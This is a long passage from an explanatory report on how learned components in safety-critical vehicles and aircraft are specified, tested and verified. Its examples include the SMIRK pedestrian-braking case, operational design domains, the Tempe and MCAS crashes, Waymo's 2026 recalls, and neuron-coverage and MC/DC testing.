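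A requirement can also cover what the car does when the detector has low confidence. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested the same type of detector as SMIRK's in a driving simulator, where at first the car hit the child in every run. They then added an ordinary written rule that the car should start braking gently at a confidence of 30% and brake fully above 85%. With this rule, the car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs, although the detector hadn't changed. The car would also have braked at least gently for the child that SMIRK's detector found with a confidence of only 0.31. The rule probably also causes more unnecessary braking.

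Industry practice is less tidy. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer described high-level metrics for safety and comfort that were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". Another said the team can set a more reasonable requirement for each algorithm and sensor because it runs several in parallel, and they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) cites a survey of 188 practitioners in which project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work. They kept their documentation mainly in notebooks, files that mix code, results and comments. The survey covered machine learning generally, and safety-critical teams may well be more careful. Still, *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*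 (2026) calls the whole field immature and finds little evidence about which methods work.

### Training examples as the specification

If the training examples are the specification, as the National Academies hold, developers have to decide what those examples must contain. In finding 3-4, the Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and deciding how much data the component needs for each one and how that data must vary. They add that engineers still lack good tools for this.

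To decide how much data is enough, developers first train on small amounts and plot accuracy against the number of examples. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images and 4% after 100,000. If the pattern continues, reaching 2% will take a million images and reaching 1% will take ten million. At some point it becomes cheaper to deal with the errors elsewhere in the car, for example with a second sensor. The accuracy target is therefore a compromise between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of coping with errors. It will not be 100%, because cameras can't capture everything and learning is statistical (finding 3-1).

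Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. It is incomplete, it may not represent real road conditions, and dangerous situations are often rare in it. Training also can't serve as verification, because it adjusts the model to fit those same examples. For example, a program that stored every training image with its label and answered "no pedestrian" to everything else would fully meet a specification made of training examples, but it would never brake for a real person on the road.

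Examples can also fit more than one rule. Koopman imagines a team that trains a car's detector on images of people in orange safety shirts. The detector may learn to recognise arms and legs, or orange shirts. Both rules fit every training image, so the images can't show which one the team meant. A written requirement to detect people whatever they are wearing could make that clear.

Kuwajima and colleagues suggest treating the test data as the requirements specification, which developers should define first, from the conditions in which the car will drive. The training data are then the design, which developers may change freely to improve the test results. This deals with the program that memorises its training images, because it would fail on new ones. It doesn't deal with the orange shirts unless someone thinks to include other clothes in the test data. The white paper treats data as one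 part of the specification, alongside written requirements, and would hold both to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. This seems the most defensible position, because the examples can convey what nobody can put into words, while the written requirements state what the examples should cover, so a reviewer can look for gaps.

### SMIRK, from hazard to data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case. Borg and colleagues followed all six for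 SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, so a reader can trace each step from hazard to data.

The SMIRK team began with two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. One system requirement covers both: SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the learned part. To cover the "if", the detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision below 4 seconds. To cover the "only if", SMIRK must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data, which it does with its second network. At the system's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in 4 seconds, which fits the 80 m limit in the more detailed requirements. The table lists those detailed requirements alongside the results with both networks running.

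| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 2.3% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Images processed per second | At least 10 | About 19 at worst |

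The result for five-image sequences breaks the written requirement that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues still count it as a pass because their table of results uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone had a failure rate of 0.13%. The remaining failures came from the second network, which is meant to prevent braking for nothing but made missing real pedestrians more likely by rejecting thousands of images of them as unfamiliar.

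"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. The 94.4% is the number of correctly detected pedestrians divided by the number of all images within 80 m, including 5,880 with no pedestrian. If only images with a pedestrian are counted, the figure is 98.0%. Conventional requirements contain similar mistakes, and reviewers find them in the same way, by reading the requirement and checking the arithmetic.

The choice of 93% is harder to defend. Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in trials that it was suitable for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

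Further requirements cover robustness. Within 50 m, the detector must find pedestrians in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance. The team added size and appearance after a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the document separately and then met to compare notes. The developers deliberately limited the requirement to upright poses because they did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road. The requirements therefore also exclude wheelchair users, the first exception to the pixel rule.

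From this the team derived 20 requirements on the data, under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and each labelled rectangle may be at most 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the whole person. The data must also include every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. But the scripts that generated the images used only four speeds, from 1 to 4 m/s, so none of the figures stood still. An outsider can spot this gap without knowing anything about neural networks. It did no visible harm, as SMIRK braked in time for the stationary pedestrians in its system tests.

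Those tests had 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and SMIRK braked in all of them. In two, the car still hit the pedestrian, who started only 15 or 20 m ahead of it while it was moving. Both count as passes because the requirement was to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

### A learned function with a complete specification

Pedestrian detection is hard to specify, but some learned functions have a complete specification. Suppose a team trains a small network to imitate the braking rule from its four inputs: distance, closing speed, whether the sensors have confirmed an obstacle and whether the driver is accelerating hard. The rule gives the right output for every input, so nobody has to label examples. Distances up to 100 m in steps of 10 cm, speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s and the four combinations of the two yes/no inputs make 1,000 × 200 × 4 = 800,000 cases. A computer can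 quickly compare the network with the rule on all of them, and any disagreement is an error.

Some tasks, such as recognising people, lack a specification, but not every learned function does. Researchers trained networks to imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, because a large table of answers may not fit in an embedded computer's memory. The tables specify what these networks should output, so the networks also copy any mistakes in the tables.

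### Precise requirements that were wrong

Bennaceur and colleagues use a formula from requirements engineering that helps to locate such mistakes:

D, S ⊨ R.

R is what people want, S is the machine's specification and D is a set of assumptions about the world. The symbol ⊨ means that if D and S hold, R must hold too. In the braking example, R is that the car doesn't hit the pedestrian, S is to brake below 1.4 seconds and D includes the assumption that the asphalt is dry, so the rule fails on ice.

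Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which ran conventional software. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

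The final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements. Boeing had justified this design by assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the several alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at once. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but according to a US House of Representatives committee (2020), one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

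The false part of the formula was D, the assumption about pilots. Testing the code against its requirements could not have exposed this, even with thorough tests and a complete specification. But the assumption was explicit enough for investigators to identify it, and Boeing could write new requirements. The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

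## Why the operating conditions can never be fully listed

Boeing could correct its assumption about pilots once investigators had identified it. A self-driving car in city traffic depends on many more assumptions, about roads, weather and other people's behaviour, and nobody has a complete list of them. Developers limit the problem by stating the conditions in which the car may drive.

### Domain, tests and training data

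SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving, J3016, calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). They include weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Any situation is either inside the ODD or outside it. For example, SMIRK's rural road is outside its ODD at night.

The set of test scenarios is a much smaller, finite list of situations that testers choose, mostly from inside the ODD, with a few from outside to check that the car will not drive there. The training distribution describes which situations appear in the training data and how often. An ODD does not specify how often conditions arise, so one that arises once in ten years is as much a part of it as one that arises every minute. SMIRK's ODD and system tests included pedestrians standing still, but its training images did not.

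A company can also expand its ODD much faster than it gathers evidence. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* mentions that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for the robotaxi company on 21 November 2025, adding San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state. Data from San Francisco may not represent the streets in these new areas.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in service. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may have gaps, or they may come from a simulator, as all of SMIRK's did. The third cause is that some things happen more or less often in service than in the training data, for example when a hospital with many rural patients adopts an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

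This last kind of shift can occur within the ODD. The classifier that recognised 96% of pedestrians in fine weather and 70% in rain recognised 88.2% overall where it rained 30% of the time. Where it rains 60% of the time, the same classifier, with the same ODD, recognises only 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 70 = 80.4%.

### Closed and open domains

Some domains are much easier to describe. The software that decides how much fuel to inject into a petrol engine might read four sensors, which measure engine speed, coolant temperature, air pressure and pedal position. Each quantity has physical limits, so a reading far beyond them means the sensor is broken. The software can detect such a reading with one comparison.

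If each of the four sensors can give 1,024 readings, there are 1,024⁴ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to test. But the engineers know what the four quantities are, and they know from physics that an engine at 3,010 revolutions per minute behaves much like one at 3,000, so they can test the extremes and a grid of points in between. A domain is closed if engineers can name every quantity that matters and give its range. This one is nearly closed, though the list leaves out contaminated fuel, for instance.

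The National Academies use "open world" for a setting where a system will meet new kinds of things even inside its operational design domain (ODD). A city street is one such setting. Rental electric scooters hardly existed before 2017, and within about a year they were all over many cities. An ODD of "city streets in dry weather" would have had the same wording before and after the scooters arrived.

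Whether a domain is open depends on the task, not on whether the software is learned. The small network that imitated the braking rule had a closed domain of 800,000 cases. MCAS was conventional software, but its safety depended on how pilots would react to a confusing set of alarms. A driving program written entirely by hand would have to handle the same scooters as a learned one. In practice, learned software and open domains tend to occur together, because developers turn to learning for tasks they can't write rules for, and most of those tasks have open domains.

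### Counting the combinations

Suppose developers try to list the conditions on a street using ten attributes, such as lighting, weather, road layout and what the pedestrian is doing, with five possible values for each. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulated test, a single computer would need almost 19 years to test them all, but a thousand computers would need about a week. Five more attributes would multiply the number of combinations by 3,125, and the thousand computers would then need 58 years.

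The usual shortcut is pairwise testing, in which testers look for a small set of tests that combines every value of each attribute with every value of every other attribute at least once. Two attributes with five values each have 25 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them, so the set needs at least 25 tests. That many tests can cover at most six such attributes, so ten attributes need somewhat more, but a few dozen are enough.

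Testing single conditions and pairs of conditions often works well for conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failures in medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found that one condition or a pair of conditions was enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of them. There is less reason to expect so few conditions to trigger most failures in a pedestrian detector, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels at once.

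Pairwise testing leaves out most combinations of three values. Ten attributes form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of values, for a total of 15,000. Each test contains 120 of these, so 40 tests contain at most 4,800 and miss at least 68%. One of the missing combinations could be darkness, a road without a crosswalk and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

Testers could add more tests to catch the triples, but no number of extra tests from the same table will reveal an attribute missing from it. With a fixed list, companies may also fit their cars to the known scenarios, as the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). The ITF recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. It also expects scenario tests to give less assurance about rare cases, for which there are few data.

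### Many kinds of rare event

Each missing case may be too rare to matter on its own, but the total frequency of such cases also depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman made this argument in a 2018 paper on the "heavy tail" of surprises. The table applies it to two imaginary fleets, each of which drives 10 million miles and then perfectly fixes every kind of dangerous surprise it has met.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
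|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Frequency of all kinds together | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 10,000 miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds not yet met | Under 0.01% | About 90% |
| Frequency after the fixes | Almost never | Once per 11,000 miles |

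If a kind of surprise should occur n times on average in the miles driven, the standard formula e⁻ⁿ gives the chance that it hasn't occurred yet. The share of surprises not yet met is therefore 0.00005 for the first fleet, where n is 10, and 0.905 for the second, where n is 0.1. The second fleet is hardly any safer, even after about a thousand good repairs.

A company can estimate which situation it is in. By a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly

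(kinds met exactly once) / (all surprises met).

In the second fleet, about 905 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be about 0.9, as it should be. In the first fleet, it would be close to zero. The formula assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so the estimate becomes unreliable when the company opens in a new city. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same kind of surprise.

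### Known, unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a limitation of the intended function that causes such harm. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as when the braking rule ignores ice, or in performance, as when SMIRK's detector assigns a confidence of only 0.31 to a child.

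The standard divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses dry asphalt and the car stops in time | A pedestrian crosses ice and the car brakes too late |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the situation, but the car copes | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the car causes harm |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones with randomised tests, long drives and studies of accidents. Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown row to the known row, and a successful fix then moves it from the hazardous column to the non-hazardous one.

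Nobody can count the scenarios in the bottom right-hand corner, and the standard doesn't require that corner to be empty. Developers instead have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under DO-178C or ISO 26262, by contrast, a developer can finish tracing a written list of requirements to code and tests. Aiming for acceptable remaining risk is more realistic for a car in traffic, but whether a developer has achieved it is harder for an assessor to judge.

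### Noticing the unfamiliar

If developers can't list everything in advance, the car has to notice when it meets something new. The National Academies conclude in finding 3-3 that systems in open worlds need an "outer loop". In this loop, the car detects the new thing and responds cautiously. The developers then collect examples of it, retrain the detector and, if necessary, change how the car behaves.

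Detection is the least reliable step. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with its representations of familiar ones, but a network learns to represent only what its training task required. If every lorry in the training images is upright, the network may not have learned to represent tilt, and it may represent an overturned lorry much like an ordinary one. More varied training data help, but nobody can guarantee that they vary in every way that will matter.

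Testing a novelty detector is also difficult. Engineers can hold back some kinds of object during training and check whether the detector flags them as new. However, once they have enough pictures of a new kind of object, they will usually want to train on them, and then it is no longer new to the system. The measured error rate is valid only if the held-back objects are typical of the unfamiliar objects the detector will encounter later. According to the National Academies' finding 3-7, nobody can check this before deployment.

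Detecting that the car has left its ODD raises a similar problem. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on an approved road, but recognising fog may require a camera and another learned component, which makes its own mistakes. Developers train this component on examples from around the edge of the ODD, then choose how sensitive to make it. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image means 36 false alarms an hour. Lowering the sensitivity reduces false alarms but causes the component to miss more real departures.

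These findings also complicate finding 3-8, in which the National Academies call for verified accuracy throughout the operating conditions. Engineers can do this in a closed domain, but in an open domain they can verify accuracy only for the scenarios on their list, and the ODD also contains situations that no one has listed. For open domains, the demand is best read as covering the listed scenarios, with caution and the outer loop for the rest.

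### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

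Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict where she was going. It detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by another second, which Uber had designed it to do to avoid braking for false alarms. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed to the crash.

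The crash is weak evidence that operating conditions are impossible to list. Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and a reviewer could easily have added that condition. In ISO 21448 terms, the specification was insufficient for a knowable scenario.

The Tempe crash is better evidence about the limits of an ODD. Herzberg was on a road and at an hour that Uber had chosen for testing. Even if Uber's ODD had specified "no pedestrians outside crosswalks", she would still have been there. An ODD restricts where and when the car drives, but it doesn't control what other people do.

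### Floods and closed freeways

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls show what happens when a company restricts where its cars go. Both concern the automated driving system as a whole, and Waymo does not say in its filings whether a learned component or hand-written code was at fault.

The first recall, 26E026, followed an incident involving an empty car on 20 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo says the car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, and slowed down but still drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

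Waymo called this an interim remedy. The regulator, NHTSA, listed the remedy as "not supplied" in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required an amended report describing one. No such report had been found by early December 2026, although one may exist.

The restriction did not fully solve the problem either. In May, after the interim remedy, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of trouble with flooded streets. On 18 November it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that by then one of its cars had blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled on a flooded street.

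Waymo did file a final remedy for the other recall, 26E035, which concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the chronology. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, because the software had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

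On 16 June Waymo began installing new software, which recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June, and the amended recall report followed on 2 July. According to that report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) dates the announcement of the return of freeway service to the end of July.

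Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to the new recall documents reported in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and its statement that the latest incidents followed Waymo's earlier corrective actions.

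Waymo stopped freeway trips across the United States and on 19 November filed another recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for the recall is still in development, and the cars remain off freeways for now.

Outsiders can't tell from the incident counts whether the June software failed, because without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, they can't tell whether incidents became rarer. The incidents also varied. Closed ramps, cones beside an open-looking lane and a rolling police roadblock, which one car tried to overtake in November, all mean "do not drive here", but they look quite different on camera. The second imaginary fleet would produce this pattern, although a few dozen incidents are too few to prove that Waymo's fleet is like it.

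### When a narrower domain is a real answer

Keeping cars off freeways removes the hazard of freeway construction zones, because the car can check the restriction against a map and doesn't need to recognise cones. Flooding is harder to exclude. Waymo can check a forecast before a trip, but water can rise on a street that looked safe half an hour earlier, and the car must then rely on its own sensors and software. There is no map or forecast for pedestrians outside crosswalks, or for the stopped school buses that led to another Waymo recall.

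A restriction works when someone can use a more reliable means than the component that failed to confirm that the excluded condition is absent. The car must also be able to stop safely or leave if the condition arises during a trip. Excluding planned roadworks can work if road authorities publish accurate closures and the company loads them in time, but excluding rolling roadblocks can't, because the police may set one up within minutes.

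Physically controlling the site is more effective still. The National Academies note that an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle can have a reasonably predictable environment. A fence with a locked gate keeps strangers out of the machine's path better than a written restriction in an ODD. Public roads allow less physical control, but ITF recommends signs and markings that machines can read reliably, and direct communication between vehicles and road equipment, so that a car is less likely to meet a rare and dangerous case unprepared.

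Restrictions have drawbacks that aren't recorded in a recall notice. A taxi that avoids freeways makes the same journey on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so the total risk of the trip may go up or down. Restrictions are also hard to keep in place, because the company earns more from a larger service area. The California DMV won't lift its freeway ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

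## Traceability, review and test coverage without readable code

A restricted domain leaves fewer situations to test, but testers still have to decide when they have tested enough. With conventional software, three methods that depend on human-readable code can help them decide: linking each piece of code to a requirement, asking colleagues to read it, and measuring how much of it the tests have run.

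### What trace links and coverage are for

Traceability reveals both missing functions and code that serves no requirement. Zietsman notes that under DO-178C, such code counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

Trace links can be too coarse to catch everything. A requirement may lead to a 200-line function in which three lines do something unexpected, and structural coverage helps to find those lines. In the process described by *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests didn't exercise. Such code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Engineers may not close the gap with a test written from the code, because that would check the code against itself.

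### Four tests for the braking rule

DO-178C requires more test coverage as the software becomes more critical. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

The braking rule has three conditions, and the four tests from the first section happen to achieve MC/DC:

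| Test | Obstacle confirmed | Time to collision below 1.4 s | Driver accelerating hard | Result | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake | The car brakes when it should |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Do not brake | The time to collision matters |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Do not brake | The accelerator matters |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake | The confirmation matters |

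Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, so only that condition can explain the different result. Test 1 is enough to run every statement. Tests 1 and 4 produce both outcomes of the decision, but code that left out the other two conditions would still pass both tests.

Three yes/no conditions have eight combinations, and the table leaves out the four in which the car has two or three reasons not to brake. Leaving them out avoids only four tests, but the number avoided grows quickly as conditions are added. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for five aircraft systems from 1995, in which over 80% of the logical expressions had a single condition but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC could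 need as few as 37 tests.

MC/DC can also expose an unintended function. Suppose a programmer added `|| service_mode` to the rule so that mechanics could apply the brakes in a workshop, then forgot to remove it. That switch could stop the car on a motorway. With service mode off, all four tests pass, every statement runs and the decision evaluates to both true and false. But no test shows that `service_mode` can change the outcome, so MC/DC is incomplete. The engineer looks for a requirement on which to base the missing test, finds none, and so discovers the unintended switch.

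### The same measures on a neural network

The code that runs a neural network is short. For each neuron (a unit that combines several numbers into one), a common version does this:

`sum = bias; for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += weight[i] * input[i]; output = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;`

The last step, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer can write a requirement for this calculation, trace it to the code and have a colleague review it within a minute.

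Full coverage is just as easy to achieve. One image sends the program through these lines many thousands of times, with some sums above zero and some below, so a single test normally achieves even MC/DC. An untrained network with random weights could get the same coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the usual coverage measures can no longer be used to tell good test sets from poor ones, since one test case can give 100%.

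The weights determine the behaviour that matters, but they have no useful trace links to requirements. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. Setting one to zero would probably change the detector's confidence very slightly on many images. Each weight therefore contributes a little to meeting every requirement rather than implementing a specific one, so tracing it back can't reveal a function that no requirement calls for.

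Developers can instead trace how they produced the model, from collecting and preparing the data through training the network to deploying it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe using these records to find the cause of an anomaly and to confirm that the delivered model came from a known dataset and training setup. If a detector misses construction workers, for example, an engineer can look up how many were in the training images. But engineers can't tell from these records what each weight is for.

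*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) discusses a more general framework for aviation that NASA and the FAA helped to develop. One of its three properties is innocuity, meaning that any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour doesn't require has "no unacceptable impact". An engineer can point to the forgotten service switch and analyse it, but Koopman's imaginary detector, which learned to recognise orange shirts, has no separate part for doing so. The paper lists the control of unintended behaviour as an open research question.

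### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers tried to rescue coverage by measuring neurons. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, defined neuron coverage as

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons).

In most of the networks tested with DeepXplore, a single random input gave 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage (the share of neurons activated), so neuron coverage at least left room for further tests to raise it. DeepXplore altered images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. DeepXplore identified errors by the disagreement between networks, so these results don't show that neuron coverage finds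 faults.

Other researchers proposed finer coverage measures, including one modelled on MC/DC, and several teams then tested whether any of them worked. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that a network's coverage had only a limited correlation with its robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test image sets with the number of faults each found, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and with images that looked less natural.

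*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-driven testing with its main rival, gradient-based testing, which calculates the change to an image that will most increase the network's error. Gradient-based testing again found more defects and did more to make networks robust. However, retraining on its images didn't repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two methods may find different kinds of defect.

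*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) also found problems with NLC, a leading coverage measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so adding tests can reduce coverage. NLC's designers had dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

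Kim and colleagues also question how researchers judge such measures. Most studies use images deliberately altered to fool the network, although networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. A test set made up entirely of difficult cases may reveal many faults but leave most normal behaviour untested, so achieving high coverage and finding faults are different goals.

Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on five language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026). Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at recognising a varied test set, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups on one definition of variety and 30 on another. A tester could use them to detect that a test set lacks variety, but they support a much weaker claim than MC/DC does.

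The analogy between neurons and lines of code was probably wrong from the start. A programmer writes a line for a purpose, and a tester who runs it can compare the result with that purpose. Neuron coverage is the same whether a neuron responds strongly to a picture for a good reason or a bad one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly objects that neuron coverage measures don't account for the statistical nature of a network's behaviour.

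### ISO 26262, clause by clause

Coverage is only one of the techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki checked whether every requirement in the first edition of Part 6 still made sense for a learned component. The table gives some of their verdicts.

| Technique | Verdict for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Redundant channels, range checks, interface tests, tests of memory and processor use | Work much as before |
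| Plausibility checks, tests based on requirements | Work as far as the partial specification reaches |
| Fault injection (deliberately introducing errors) | Needs adapting, for example by altering weights at random |
| Structural coverage | Needs different measures |
| Coding rules, such as avoiding global variables and recursion | Do not apply |
| Walk-throughs and inspections | Fail unless people can interpret the model |

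The techniques that still work mostly consider only the component's inputs and outputs, or protect the rest of the car from it. Those that fail depend on someone reading the code. Some learned components can still be read, however. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, has branches like ordinary code, and Salay and Czarnecki note that MC/DC applies to it directly. They would require developers to justify using any model that is harder to interpret than the task demands.

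Two of their conclusions are disputable. They expected new measures such as neuron coverage to serve the purpose of structural coverage, which looks optimistic after the later studies. They also ruled out back-to-back testing, in which engineers run a design model and the finished code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But the engineers who compared a trained aircraft-weight network with its deployed version did something very similar.

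Salay and Czarnecki also found a conflict over what counts as passing a test. Under ISO 26262, developers must treat every failed test as serious, at every safety level, because they can correct any software error they know about. A learned component normally fails some of its tests. SMIRK, for example, missed 3.2% of the pedestrians within 50 m and still met its requirement. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers set a maximum error rate from the safety requirements and also check why the component passed or failed each test, since it can pass for the wrong reason, as when a detector finds a man because of his orange shirt.

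### Proving something about every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a certain property for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has run. It doesn't require a person to understand the weights. Suppose a tiny network imitates the braking rule for a car closing at 12 m/s. Its only input is the distance d in metres, and the car brakes if the score s is above zero:

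s = max(0, 20 − d) − 2 × max(0, d − 15).

The rule requires braking at every distance below 16.8 m. Up to 15 m, the second term is zero, so s = 20 − d, which is at least 5, and the car brakes. From 15 to 16.8 m, both terms count:

s = 20 − d − 2(d − 15) = 50 − 3d.

This falls below zero at about 16.67 m, so at 16.7 m the network fails to brake although the rule requires it. A tester who tried every whole metre would miss the error, since the network and the rule agree at 16 m and 17 m.

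Each ReLU is either on or off, and once a program has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear arithmetic remains, which standard methods can solve. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a network with n ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### ACAS Xu

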